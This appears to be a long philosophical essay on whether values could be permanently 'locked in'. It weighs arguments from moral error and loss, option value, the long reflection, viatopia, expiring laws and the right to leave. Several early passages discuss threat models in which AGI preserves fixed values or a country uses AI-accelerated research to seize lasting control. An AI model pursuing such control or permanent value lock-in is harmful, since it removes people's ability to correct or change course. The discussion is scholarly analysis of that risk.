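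Even if the effect is real, it could be fairly easy to reverse. People can check facts elsewhere or stop trusting a chatbot, and companies can train models on sources other than human opinion or tailor a chatbot to each user. Qiu and colleagues think tailoring would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Individuals might then become more fixed in their opinions while society as a whole stayed diverse. The slower route would be most dangerous combined with the faster one, if opinion had already narrowed when somebody built institutions to enforce it.

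### Why values might keep changing

Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case that it could happen has been thin. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his own main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since argued for the possibility in much more detail, though their argument still depends on machines that haven't been built.

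Hanson's main objection is that immortality does not prevent change. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age as people do, but programmers keep altering it, and it tends to stop working as the systems around it change. He sees little reason to expect an AGI's values to be much more stable.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can reply that a city has no perfect copy of its founders to consult, whereas an AGI could compare itself with the original and correct any difference. This is a good answer to accidental drift, but it works less well when circumstances change and people have to decide what the old values now require. MacAskill told Patel about Benjamin Franklin, who left money to Boston and Philadelphia to support young craftsmen, with payments to be made over two centuries. The funds survived, but by the end their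 original purpose made little sense. Even consulting the founders may not settle such questions. Madison and Hamilton both helped secure the American constitution, but within a few years they were arguing about whether it allowed a national bank. An original AGI would probably give more consistent answers than two politicians. But if the constitution it was applying didn't clearly cover a new case, the AGI would have to make a fresh decision, and a long series of such decisions might lead to results its makers never intended.

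Sceptics also doubt that any power could get rid of all its rivals. Schliesser notes that the prediction of a lock-in lasting millions of years assumes that most of the great powers would agree, which he thinks is utopian to expect while they are under stress from climate change. Hanson thinks one power could take over alone only if a single AI system improved extremely fast and left every competitor behind, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would probably meet alien civilisations in about a billion years.

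MacAskill replies that a takeover need not be so sudden. He argues that if AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI, a country with a small lead could soon have an overwhelming one, and strong reasons to protect it. This could happen without agreement among the great powers, but only if rivals fail to catch up, steal the technology or attack while they still can.

Patel asked MacAskill whether settling space would prevent lock-in, since a ruler could hardly control people many light years away. MacAskill agreed that groups who settled different star systems with different values could preserve that variety for a very long time, but he worried that someone would gain control before those settlements existed. His rough guess in 2022 was that this had perhaps a 10 per cent chance of happening within the lifetimes of people then alive.

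## What progress and trade-off each imply for locking in present values

Suppose a well-meaning government gained the power to make its moral values permanent. It would enforce values that most thoughtful people around it already hold, such as religious freedom and the equality of men and women. Viewing moral change as progress supports the argument that lock-in would preserve hidden mistakes, while viewing it as a trade-off supports the argument that lock-in would permanently exclude other good ways of life. The two views differ on whether lock-in could ever become acceptable.

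### The argument from error

The argument has four steps:

1. Earlier societies did serious wrongs that most of their members did not recognise as wrong.
2. People today are in much the same position, so their morality probably contains serious mistakes that they cannot see.
3. A society that can still change its values has some chance of finding and correcting its mistakes.
4. Lock-in would remove that chance, so it would probably preserve serious wrongs for a very long time.

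The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) defends the first two steps in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. They had made real progress and could not tell how much remained. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that our generation is the first to get everything right. The first generation to do so would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

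The Romans thought slavery was permissible and we think it is not, so at least one side is wrong, even if, as a sceptic might reply, present morality is too unreliable to be trusted when it condemns the Romans. This assumes that the question has a single right answer, which is easy to believe about slavery but harder to believe about how closely neighbours should be bound to one another. A defender of the trade-off reading can therefore accept the argument from error for some parts of present morality and reject it for others.

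Williams's other reason for expecting mistakes, which does not depend on history, is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It can be wrong about who counts morally, what harms them, how severely to punish criminals, or how much it owes to poor people abroad, and on many of these questions it can err in either direction. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing on a large scale for which many members of a society share responsibility. Suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure that each of 15 practices in her society is not a catastrophe. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all 15 are correct is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent. She should then think it slightly more likely than not that at least one practice is catastrophic.

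The result depends heavily on how the possible mistakes are related. If all 15 judgements rested on one assumption about who matters, they might all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a catastrophe could be as low as 5 per cent. If no two of the mistakes could occur together, the chance would be 75 per cent. Williams expects many of them to exclude each other, since a society cannot punish the same crime both too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks a full list would have far more than 15 items.

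Williams writes for moral realists, but the argument does not need realism. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that an anti-realist can substitute the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection for the realist's correct moral view. On the problem-solving model, the hidden mistakes would be problems a society has not noticed or has wrongly dismissed. MacAskill wants people to assume they have almost no idea what the best achievable future would be like, and thinks committing now to a particular vision of it "would be a great mistake".

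The third step gives only a chance of correction, because some victims, such as farm animals, cannot protest. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill add in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people may one day design digital minds that enjoy a kind of servitude and never complain, though the servitude might still be bad. A society could be free to change how it treats such beings and still never consider doing so.

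### The argument from loss

The argument from loss begins with Berlin's claim about values:

1. Some good ways of life exclude each other by their nature, so no society can offer all of them.
2. Any values that govern a whole society will therefore close off some good ways of life, even if those values contain no mistakes.
3. Without lock-in, later generations can sometimes reopen what an earlier one closed, or strike a different balance.
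4. Lock-in would prevent this, so the exclusion would become permanent.

Suppose a world government permanently guarantees everyone the freedom to leave home. This may be an excellent value, and the government may have made no mistake, but nobody will ever again live among neighbours who can be counted on to stay. Making the old village permanent instead would have ended the freedom to leave for good.

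The third premise is true only of some losses. Nobody can now become a samurai, whether or not anyone locks in present values, so lock-in would not cause that loss. It would add the loss of ways of life that people could still restore, and of good ones that nobody has thought of yet. The size of this further loss also depends on how much the permanent values cover. A complete code for work, worship and family life would close off far more than a rule against torture, which closes off very little that anyone should want.

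The argument from error weakens as moral understanding improves. If people examined their morality carefully for a thousand years and kept finding fewer mistakes, lock-in would become less likely to preserve a serious one, though they would have to make sure they had not simply stopped looking. The argument from loss does not weaken, because even someone who understood ethics perfectly could not combine the life of a nun with that of a mother. Such a person might think the loss was greater than we do, since they would know of more good lives.

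The argument from error is therefore a reason to delay lock-in until people know enough. If the argument from loss is sound, it counts against lock-in at any time, although the loss might still be worth accepting to prevent something worse.

### What waiting is worth

Moral option value is the benefit of leaving a moral decision open so that later understanding can inform it. Economists use the same idea for decisions such as whether to dam a wild valley. A country can build the dam later but can't get the valley back once it is flooded, so it has a reason to wait if it may learn how much the valley is worth.

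In an invented example with two value systems, the right one produces a future worth 100 and the wrong one a future worth 40. People think there is a 0.6 chance that their present values are the right ones. If they lock them in now, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. If they wait until they know which system is right and then adopt it, they get 100, so waiting is worth 24 more than locking in now.

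Waiting may also be dangerous, because a war or a tyrant could destroy everything of value in the meantime. If the chance of such a loss is *r*, waiting yields 100 × (1 − *r*) on average, which is more than 76 as long as *r* is below 24 per cent. People who are surer of their present values have less to gain from waiting, so they should accept less risk.

| Chance that present values are right | Average result of locking in now | Result of waiting safely | Risk of total loss at which waiting stops paying |
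|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 76 | 100 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 88 | 100 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 97 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

At 0.95 confidence in present values, even a 4 per cent risk of total loss would make it better to lock them in at once. Someone worried about error could therefore come to favour lock-in if she became confident enough or the world became dangerous enough.

The example also assumes that people will learn the truth and act on it. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a philosophy master's thesis, questions this assumption in a related argument. Some writers value preventing human extinction partly because later generations could still decide whether humanity should continue. The thesis replies that this option has value only if those generations are able and motivated to change course. But such people would probably have made their future a good one,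 so they would rarely need the option. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, quoted in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, add that most of the bad in possible futures probably comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would.

This objection applies only partly to lock-in. Wise and capable people would rarely have reason to choose extinction, but they might often have reason to correct their values, and that ability may be what makes their future good. The objection is more serious if later people may be foolish or cruel. If they have only a 0.7 chance of settling on the right system, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, which is only 6 more than locking in now. If the chance is 0.5, the expected value of waiting falls to 70, and locking in now is better. Even when waiting is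 otherwise safe, it is better than locking in only if later people will be better judges than people today.

If neither value system is better, as may be true of the village and the city, there is no right answer to discover, so this benefit of waiting disappears. But someone who is undecided between the progress and trade-off readings still has a reason to keep the decision open. If she thinks there is an even chance that a right answer exists, waiting is worth half of 24 to her, or 12.

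Someone who is certain of the trade-off reading needs another reason for openness. She might value variety, because a world with both villages and cities contains more kinds of good life than a world with only one of them. But a government could lock in variety by permanently reserving half the world for villages and half for cities. Valuing variety is therefore a reason not to lock everyone into the same way of life, but it doesn't settle whether a mixed arrangement should be permanent.

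A better reason against lock-in is that some people would choose differently, and their claims count. If people can reasonably prefer either the village or the city, a woman born in a permanent village who would rather live in the city can object that others decided for her without any reason she has to accept. A government might try to avoid this complaint by raising children who never want to leave. Parents shape their children's wishes too, but the children of even very strict parents can meet other people and change their minds. A government that made this impossible would prevent the complaint without justifying the choice it had made for them.

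Even if the trade-off reading is correct, people may still have something to learn. They cannot be sure what their great-grandchildren will want or what their circumstances will be. A way of life that suits farmers may be miserable for people who no longer need to farm. This uncertainty gives people some reason to leave the choice open, though they would be learning about people rather than about which value is higher.

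### Whether reflection would reach one answer

Waiting for the right answer makes most sense if people who thought long and carefully enough would eventually agree on it. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely, even in reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would both converge on an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it.

Almost everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people who value them may still disagree about what matters in itself. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want can both vote for a new hospital. If technology gave them much greater power over their lives, the first might aim for a state of pure bliss in which people had hardly any wishes left, and the second might find this horrifying.

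People also have practical reasons to agree with those around them. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the case to show how outward conformity can eventually change what people believe. Much of today's agreement could come from similar pressures, and might not outlast them.

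Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go. But if their directions differ by even one degree, they will be nearly two miles apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so we can infer little from present agreement about where more reflection would lead. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Two people who wander downhill in the same valley will both reach the river, and a moral realist may think that moral truth would make people's views converge in much the same way.

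Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that agreement is more likely if realism is true, but they think the moral truth might strike most people as alien. A woman who suspects that an argument would convince her to give away most of her money may decline to hear it, or she may hear it, agree and keep the money. Discovering the moral truth would therefore not ensure that people acted on it.

If moral realism is false, each person can only ask what she would value after reflecting in the way she thinks best. People also disagree about how best to reflect. One may trust her immediate reactions to particular cases, while another gives them up for a simple theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such choices "free parameters" and see no reason to expect different people to make them in the same way. To reach the same values, even two utilitarians who cared only about pleasure would have to agree on which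 experiences were best, out of a vast range that nobody has had yet.

Reflection might not lead even one person to a single answer. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last of a series of posts defending moral anti-realism, Lukas Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat where you can take as long as you like to decide what to value. An AI adviser answers your questions and runs simulations, including one in which a copy of you reads the same philosophers in a different order. You would have to decide whether to bring friends, since solitude might distort your thinking but your friends would influence it. You would also have to choose whether to enhance your mind and when to stop reflecting.

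Different decisions might leave you with different values, and there might be no fact about which of them were really yours. Gloor calls such values under-defined and compares them with athletic fitness. A person who wants to become as fit as possible may discover that a marathon runner and a sprinter are both very fit but have quite different bodies. She will not find out which one she had been aiming at by learning more about sport.

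Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gives the more everyday example of a child who hates all violence. He may grow up to be a pacifist, or he may come to believe that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Both views develop the same early feeling, and Ammann does not think the feeling alone determines which one the child will adopt. His experiences and the ideas he meets will affect the outcome.

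If Gloor is right, people could reflect forever without finding a single correct set of values, or they could stop and pick one of several defensible results. The argument from loss would apply to locking in that result, just as it does to locking in present values. But reflection could still be useful. Every reasonable way of reflecting might lead people to reject slavery, for example, even if different ways led to different answers about how large families should be. People could correct the mistakes that every reasonable way of reflecting revealed and leave the other questions open.

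Gloor sees no reason why people could not reasonably make some moral commitments before they finish reflecting, since even setting up the retreat requires judgement calls. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes that "you must actively create yourself". This is a good defence of personal commitment, which leaves other people free to choose differently. It does not extend to lock-in, because a generation that locked in its values would be choosing for everyone who came after it.

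### The case for entrenchment

Entrenching a value makes it hard to change, and full lock-in is an extreme form of entrenchment. One reason to entrench good values is that people may abandon them without learning anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several changes that a utilitarian might count as moral regress. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. The rise in imprisonment has caused enormous suffering. A utilitarian who thinks it good to create more happy people might also regret that families have shrunk. If American women had continued to average at least four children each, the country would now have over a billion people. Many others would see smaller families as a gain for women, so what counts as regress is open to dispute.

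The causes of past moral change may also stop producing good results. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal values may have spread because societies that held them prospered in the industrial age. If so, we should not expect the trend to continue once machines do nearly all the work and human labour loses its economic value. Later people would then hold different values because their economy had changed, without being better judges. In the invented example, this would remove the benefit of waiting.

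If economic forces make our successors' values suspect, they should make our own suspect too, so a supporter of entrenchment needs separate evidence for the values she wants to protect. She has it for the abolition of slavery, because slaves resisted slavery and freed people did not ask to return to it, but she may have much less for a fashionable opinion about what makes a good career. The danger that values will drift supports entrenching the convictions with the best evidence rather than present morality as a whole.

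A defender of the trade-off reading could instead argue that if our successors' values will be no better than ours, we seem to have no reason to make way for them. We may also reasonably be attached to what we have. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly better. For example, a woman who loves her village might fairly say that she wants it to survive and does not need to prove it is better than the city.

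This is a good reason for her to keep the village going and teach her children its customs, but a poor reason to prevent her great-grandchildren from leaving. If neither way of life is better, they have no more reason to accept her preference than she has to accept theirs, and they are the ones who will live with the result.

Writing on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson suspects that a great many people would like to lock in current values because they think they already know the best ones and fear that those would lose an evolutionary competition. He does not share their wish. He accepts that competition might make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they would converge much faster if central organisations or worldwide mobs gained the power to regulate competition. He directs this warning at MacAskill, who wants a power strong enough to limit competition while people reflect.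 It applies even more directly to anyone who would use such a power to preserve present values.

In the invented example, locking in present values was safe and yielded 76 on average. Suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance that whoever gains the power to lock them in will use it for other ends and destroy everything of value. Trying to lock them in would then yield 0.8 × 76, or about 61, on average, and waiting would be better if its own risk of total loss was below about 39 per cent.

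Hanson's scepticism also weakens the case for waiting. He doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, and therefore expects little from it in future. If he is right, later generations may have different values without having learned much. He thinks more deliberation would probably do no harm, but he objects to the concentration of power that might be needed to arrange it.

### Prohibitions that might deserve permanence

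The case for entrenchment is strongest for a few prohibitions, such as those on slavery and torture, which are among the limits that Berlin thought no society should cross. The argument from error has little force because it is very hard to imagine a discovery that would show slavery to be acceptable. The argument from loss has little force either, because no good way of life depends on owning people. In the invented example, waiting is worth only 0.06 if someone is 99.9 per cent sure of a value. A society that kept reopening the question of slavery would also give anyone who might be enslaved good reason to be afraid.

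Feeling sure of a value is not enough to justify locking it in, however. In 1861, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment in the hope of preventing a civil war. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. Williams thinks even slavery's defenders should have realised that they might be wrong, and that risking a disastrous war was better than irrevocably committing the country to a policy that might turn out to be abhorrent.

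Williams makes a similar complaint about the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the alcohol trade in the United States from 1920. The amendment put the ban itself in the constitution, although Congress could have proposed one that only gave it the power to ban alcohol by ordinary law. As a result, a later majority who had lived under Prohibition and thought it a failure would still need a supermajority to end it. Williams finds it arrogant to bind people who will know more than you do.

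The "eternity clause" in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is a more sympathetic example. It forbids weakening the protection of human dignity or the principles that make Germany a democratic and federal state under the rule of law. Its drafters knew how easily the previous constitution had failed. In 1933 the German parliament voted, by the two-thirds majority that constitution required for an amendment, to let Hitler's government make laws by itself.

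Williams's complaint about Prohibition is much less convincing when applied to Germany's Basic Law. The people who wrote it had lived under a dictatorship, and each year fewer living Germans have. Later generations usually know more about how a rule has worked but may know less about what it was meant to prevent. This is a reason to entrench some protections while people still remember why they need them.

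The clause has not fixed what human dignity requires. In 1957, under a constitution that declared human dignity inviolable, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a law under which West Germany imprisoned men for having sex with other men. Parliament first relaxed the law in 1969 and repealed the rest in 1994. In a 1977 case about life imprisonment, the Court held that a prisoner must have a real chance of regaining his freedom. It added that any judgement about what dignity requires rests on present knowledge and cannot claim to be valid for all time. A vague principle leaves room to correct mistakes, but it can protect people badly in the meantime.

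The clause also protects some things that are much more debatable than a ban on torture. Germans cannot abolish their federal system by amendment, even if they come to think that a single central government, like those of many other democracies, would work better. Nor can they amend the constitution to replace democracy with rule by religious leaders, which some devout citizens might sincerely want. There are good reasons to forbid this, but doing so closes off a way of life.

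Even the eternity clause may not be permanent. Under its last article, the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution could abandon human dignity. The clause makes it hard for a majority to destroy democracy in a crisis but leaves judges and voters free to reconsider what its principles mean. Full lock-in could remove that freedom. If a machine had permanently enforced German judges' 1957 understanding of dignity, men would still be going to prison for having sex with other men.

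## Proposals for keeping moral options open

German judges could reconsider what dignity requires because their courts kept working and nobody had made the old answer permanent. Some writers want humanity as a whole to be able to reconsider its values in this way. Most of their proposals are much more ambitious than a constitution. Each also locks something in, because people cannot keep a choice open without protecting the conditions they need to make it.

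### The long reflection

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival, has proposed with MacAskill that humanity proceed in three stages. People would first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a very low level. They would then spend a long time working out what is worth pursuing, a period called the "long reflection", and only afterwards attempt anything vast and irreversible, such as settling other star systems. EA Forum's *Long reflection* quotes Ord's suggestion that this period last centuries or more and MacAskill's that it last perhaps a million years.

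The proposal leaves people's ultimate aims open, but it requires peace and safety and bans drastic projects for as long as the reflection lasts. If a group wanted to settle a distant planet and live by its own rules in the second century of the reflection, everyone else would have to stop it.

A long reflection would answer the argument from error if it made people better judges. It would do much less to answer the argument from loss, unless people concluded that they should preserve many ways of life.

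### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he calls a society a viatopia if it has not reached its final form but is well placed to reach a "near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life can still see that a good education will help.

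MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but most past utopias look dreadful to later readers. "Protopians", a label he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time, as Karl Popper recommended. This is close to Kitcher's view of progress. MacAskill objects that the arrival of AI far more capable than people would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need a way to decide which to tackle first. Kitcher's way of ranking problems is to have a well-informed group pick out the most urgent complaints, but the people with the most to lose from value lock-in are not yet born and cannot complain.

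Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that people have reason to want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for goods that would help a society whatever its goals. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as a wide range of possible futures, people who are willing to examine their values, and debates that the better arguments tend to win. He wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn.

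The stability requirement makes viatopia a mild form of entrenchment, though it entrenches procedures more than moral conclusions. The goods on the list are not entirely neutral either. Abundance is useful for most purposes, but a monk who thinks wealth corrupts people would not want his society to have more of it.

Viatopia answers the argument from error better than the argument from loss. MacAskill's definition allows for several near-best futures that are equally good or on a par. But if people choose city life over village life after a fair debate, nothing in the definition requires anyone to preserve the village.

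### Commitments that expire

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law should lapse after 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults alive at any time would be dead by then, so a law that lasted longer would mostly bind people who had never agreed to it. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions and bribery can prevent a repeal that most people want. Madison replied that a government which kept expiring would lose people's respect, and that the dead often leave their successors benefits as well as burdens.

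MacAskill revives the idea in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He wants major new laws and institutions to expire after a period such as 20 years unless people renew them. If AI greatly accelerated events, they could instead expire after a set amount of computation. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States joined more readily because the first terms were temporary. MacAskill thinks expiry dates are especially suitable for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space.

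MacAskill concedes that rivals might spend enormous sums competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal. He also notes that Jefferson's argument would fail if the people who made a law never died. He suspects that we should then treat a person's distant future self as if she were somebody else, so that she too would get a chance to reconsider.

An expiry date on a law mainly helps to correct errors, and it gives later people a say in the rules they live under. It can reopen a legal question but cannot bring back a way of life that disappeared while the law was in force. If Parliament had allowed Sunday trading for only 20 years, the shops might have closed again on Sundays in 2014, but many of the choirs would already have gone. Expiry dates also put good laws at risk. Few people would want a ban on slavery to lapse every 19 years unless a majority voted to renew it.

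### Many communities at once

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for "experiments of living". People are fallible, so they need to see how different ways of life turn out. People also differ, and a life that invigorates one person may crush another. The second reason would hold even if nobody made moral mistakes, so Mill's proposal addresses the argument from loss as well as the argument from error.

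In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick doubted that one kind of society could be best for people as different as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the film star Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He proposed a framework in which anyone may found a community and try to attract members, and anyone may leave. A community could be strict, for example by abolishing private property or requiring prayers five times a day, as long as its members had joined willingly. Nozick expected people to abandon the worst communities, and thought they would learn more from this than from any attempt to design the best one in advance.

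This proposal is the most direct answer to the argument from loss, because villages and cities could exist at the same time. But it fixes a rule that nobody may force others to join or stay in a community, and some authority would have to enforce that rule everywhere. Nozick acknowledged that the framework would not satisfy people who wanted to impose one way of life on everyone.

Communities that keep their members may not be the best ones. People may leave a poor village for a rich city because they need work, even if they prefer the village's way of life. Some ways of life also depend on outsiders' cooperation. A community could agree to keep Sunday free, but its members would still have to work on Sundays if their employers in the next town required it.

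### Irreversible steps and the cost of waiting

Those who favour a long reflection want to make humanity safe before it makes any irreversible decisions, but that order may be impossible. According to the EA Forum, critics such as Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson think that removing almost all the risk would require the large, irreversible decisions that the reflection was meant to postpone, including those about global government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds.

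If someone with ordinary laboratory equipment could make a virus that would kill most of humanity, a government might be able to prevent this only by watching every laboratory in the world. Doing so would require great power, which a later generation might be unable to take away.

A supporter of the long reflection can reply that irreversible decisions differ in how much they close off. A treaty on inspecting laboratories settles very little about religion or family life, even if nobody can ever withdraw from it. People could choose the most easily reversed measure that would keep them safe, and give it an expiry date if possible. This is sensible, but it gives up the idea of two separate stages. It also does not help if only drastic measures would work. People would then have to weigh the danger against the value of keeping the choice open.

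Waiting can also harm people alive today. MacAskill asks in *Viatopia* whether society should speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, or slow down to gain wisdom and security. If a cure takes fifty years instead of ten, most people who are now middle-aged will die without it.

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian who counts all possible future people equally should accept a delay of more than ten million years in settling space if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Almost all the value in this calculation belongs to people who do not yet exist. Bostrom recognised that someone who cares mainly about people alive today should be in much more of a hurry.

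The conflict is less severe if people need to delay only what they cannot undo. Ord thought humanity needed enough confidence in its broad direction before each irreversible step, but could do other things before it finished reflecting. Doctors could go on curing diseases, for example, while humanity held off on settling the galaxy. But some delays are harder to limit to irreversible steps. MacAskill's proposals for slowing AI development in general, which Forethought also published, could well delay medical discoveries. A patient who might otherwise have lived would have a real complaint, even if the delay made her descendants wiser.

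### People who do not want to explore

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that if some values are to be locked in, they should be open-minded and "morally exploratory". Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that many people are neither open-minded nor exploratory about morality and do not want to be. He thinks a society that takes moral disagreement seriously has to tolerate them too. Preserving varied values so that people can learn from them is a different aim from respecting people who believe they already have the answer.

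Schliesser draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argued in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that people's basic interest is in not having to serve ends they find repugnant, rather than in choosing their own ends. If a society spends taxes on exploring the redesign of human embryos, a devout taxpayer who thinks the practice sinful may feel that her society has made her take part in a sin, even if the experiment later ends. Schliesser notes that MacAskill's book seems never to use the word "conscience", although its main example of moral progress is Quaker abolitionism. He also complains that when MacAskill says "we" should shape future values, MacAskill speaks for a movement that nobody has authorised to legislate for humanity. Schliesser expects this to provoke indignation and political resistance.

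MacAskill partly replies to this in the same passage, saying it would be better still to remove the risk of lock-in altogether and assure everyone that it is gone. That would protect the devout woman from having other people's values locked in, including MacAskill's. A defender of openness can also distinguish open institutions from open minds. A country can let people change its laws without asking them to doubt their religion. Many of Schliesser's closed-minded citizens could live contentedly in such a country, though they would find it harder to accept what it required of their children.

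### A child's open future

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes this as a widely favoured answer to the worry that parents impose their own idea of a good life. Adults have some rights, such as the right to choose a religion, that young children cannot yet use. Feinberg pointed out that others can violate these rights before the child is able to use them. For example, anyone who cut off a two-month-old baby's legs would violate her right to walk down the street when she is older.

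Feinberg discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. The Amish are a Christian group who live mainly by farming and keep apart from much of modern life. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three Amish fathers withdrew theirs after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15. They believed high school would draw their children towards worldly ambitions and away from God. The state fined each father five dollars, but in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour.

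Justice William Douglas dissented in part. Buss recounts in *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?* that Douglas objected to the Court's focus on the parents' rights and wanted to know what the children thought. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own religious views were against high school, but the other two children in the case had not testified. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) presents the case as a test of Feinberg's right, because it shows what happens when a 15-year-old has no say in her own education.

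Feinberg thought that an education which fits a child for only one way of life permanently closes off the others. An Amish girl who leaves school at 14 will find it very hard to become a doctor. Claudia Mills replied in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003) that opening some futures closes others. If the girl instead spends four more years at school among classmates who compete for grades and plan careers, she may never be content with her mother's way of life. The same difficulty arises outside religion. Parents who let their son try ten hobbies give him many options, but probably not the life of a concert violinist, which might have required hours of daily practice from the age of five.

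Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, argues that if an "open" future means one with as many options as possible, ordinary parents constantly violate their children's right to it. He imagines a church that accepts only people baptised as infants. A father who turns down its offer of a free baptism closes an option to his daughter, but hardly anyone would say he has wronged her. Another parent takes a better job in a city where her son's new school offers no music lessons, and she too seems to do nothing wrong.

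Most philosophers who use Feinberg's idea therefore ask only for a reasonable range of options. Millum finds this more plausible, but he points out that the right to an open future does not itself determine which options belong in the range. In *No right to an open future* (2025), he argues that talk of the right obscures the considerations that matter, such as the child's interests.

Keeping options open for later generations also requires someone to judge which options are worth keeping, and that person will use their own values to do it. A society cannot keep every option, because some exclude others. For example, it cannot preserve both the freedom to leave home and an old village way of life that depends on people staying. Nor can it just keep as many options as possible, since a thousand slightly different cities would not make up for the loss of the only monastery.

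The usual view is that people should be able to examine their way of life and choose another. This value is attractive, but it competes with others. Someone who thinks the best life is one of obedience to God may see no benefit in giving her son the means to reject it. She may also believe that a faith he has chosen from several is worth less than one he has never questioned. A society that permanently guarantees openness takes a side against her and locks in its own answer to a question it claims to leave open.

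Defenders of openness sometimes reply that an open society can become closed later, whereas a closed one cannot easily open. This is true of governments, but less clearly of ways of life. Outsiders are allowed to join the Amish, but very few do, and many of those give up. A better reply is that an Amish mother wants her son to live by her values, while the son, if he comes to disagree, wants to live by his own. If he leaves, she loses something she had good reason to want, but if he has to stay, he loses control of his own life.

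Mill made a similar point about a man who sells himself into slavery. He thought the law should not enforce the sale, because a principle of freedom cannot require that people be free to give up their freedom. This argument is not neutral, but it justifies ruling out only one kind of choice. It is stronger against a generation that wants to lock in its values, because that generation would bind later ones, while the man would bind only himself.

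### Whether a right to leave is enough

A right to leave might allow a community to be as closed as it liked while keeping its members' futures open. Mill disliked Mormon polygamy, but he thought outsiders should not suppress it in Utah as long as the Mormons let dissatisfied members leave. Nozick and Kukathas also rely on the freedom to leave. If that freedom were enough, an open society would only have to require the communities within it to let their members go.

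But leaving can be extremely expensive. The Hutterites, another Christian group, own their property in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a colony in Manitoba after they joined a different church had no claim to a share of its assets. They were free to go, but they had to start again with almost nothing. Ordering the colony to pay them would have made leaving easier, but it would also have weakened the common ownership on which the colony's life depended.

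People also need to know that other ways of life exist and to have some of the skills for living them. Nozick saw that this made children a problem for his framework. He thought somebody would have to make sure children learned about the alternatives, and that some communities would object. The right to leave therefore raises the same dispute as *Yoder*, because a person who has never learned how to live anywhere else may not really be free to go.

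Most Amish children eventually choose baptism, usually around the end of adolescence, and stay. The community shuns those who break their baptismal vows much more severely than those who never take them. The high proportion who stay may mean that they find the life good, or only that they are poorly prepared for any other. To tell which, we would have to know how they would choose with a fuller education, but giving them one would change the life they were choosing.

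The success of the Amish suggests that openness excludes less than the objection implies. Their members are legally free to leave, yet the Amish population has doubled about every 20 years, mainly because families are large and most children stay. A community can keep the closeness of the old village even when its members have a right to leave, at least where they share a strong faith. But defenders of openness should admit that people lose the guarantee that their neighbours will never go.

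A right to leave protects moral options only while communities remain different. If one set of values governed the whole world, people who moved would find the same rules everywhere. The right therefore cannot replace the other safeguards against a worldwide lock-in.

### Proposals from writers on AI

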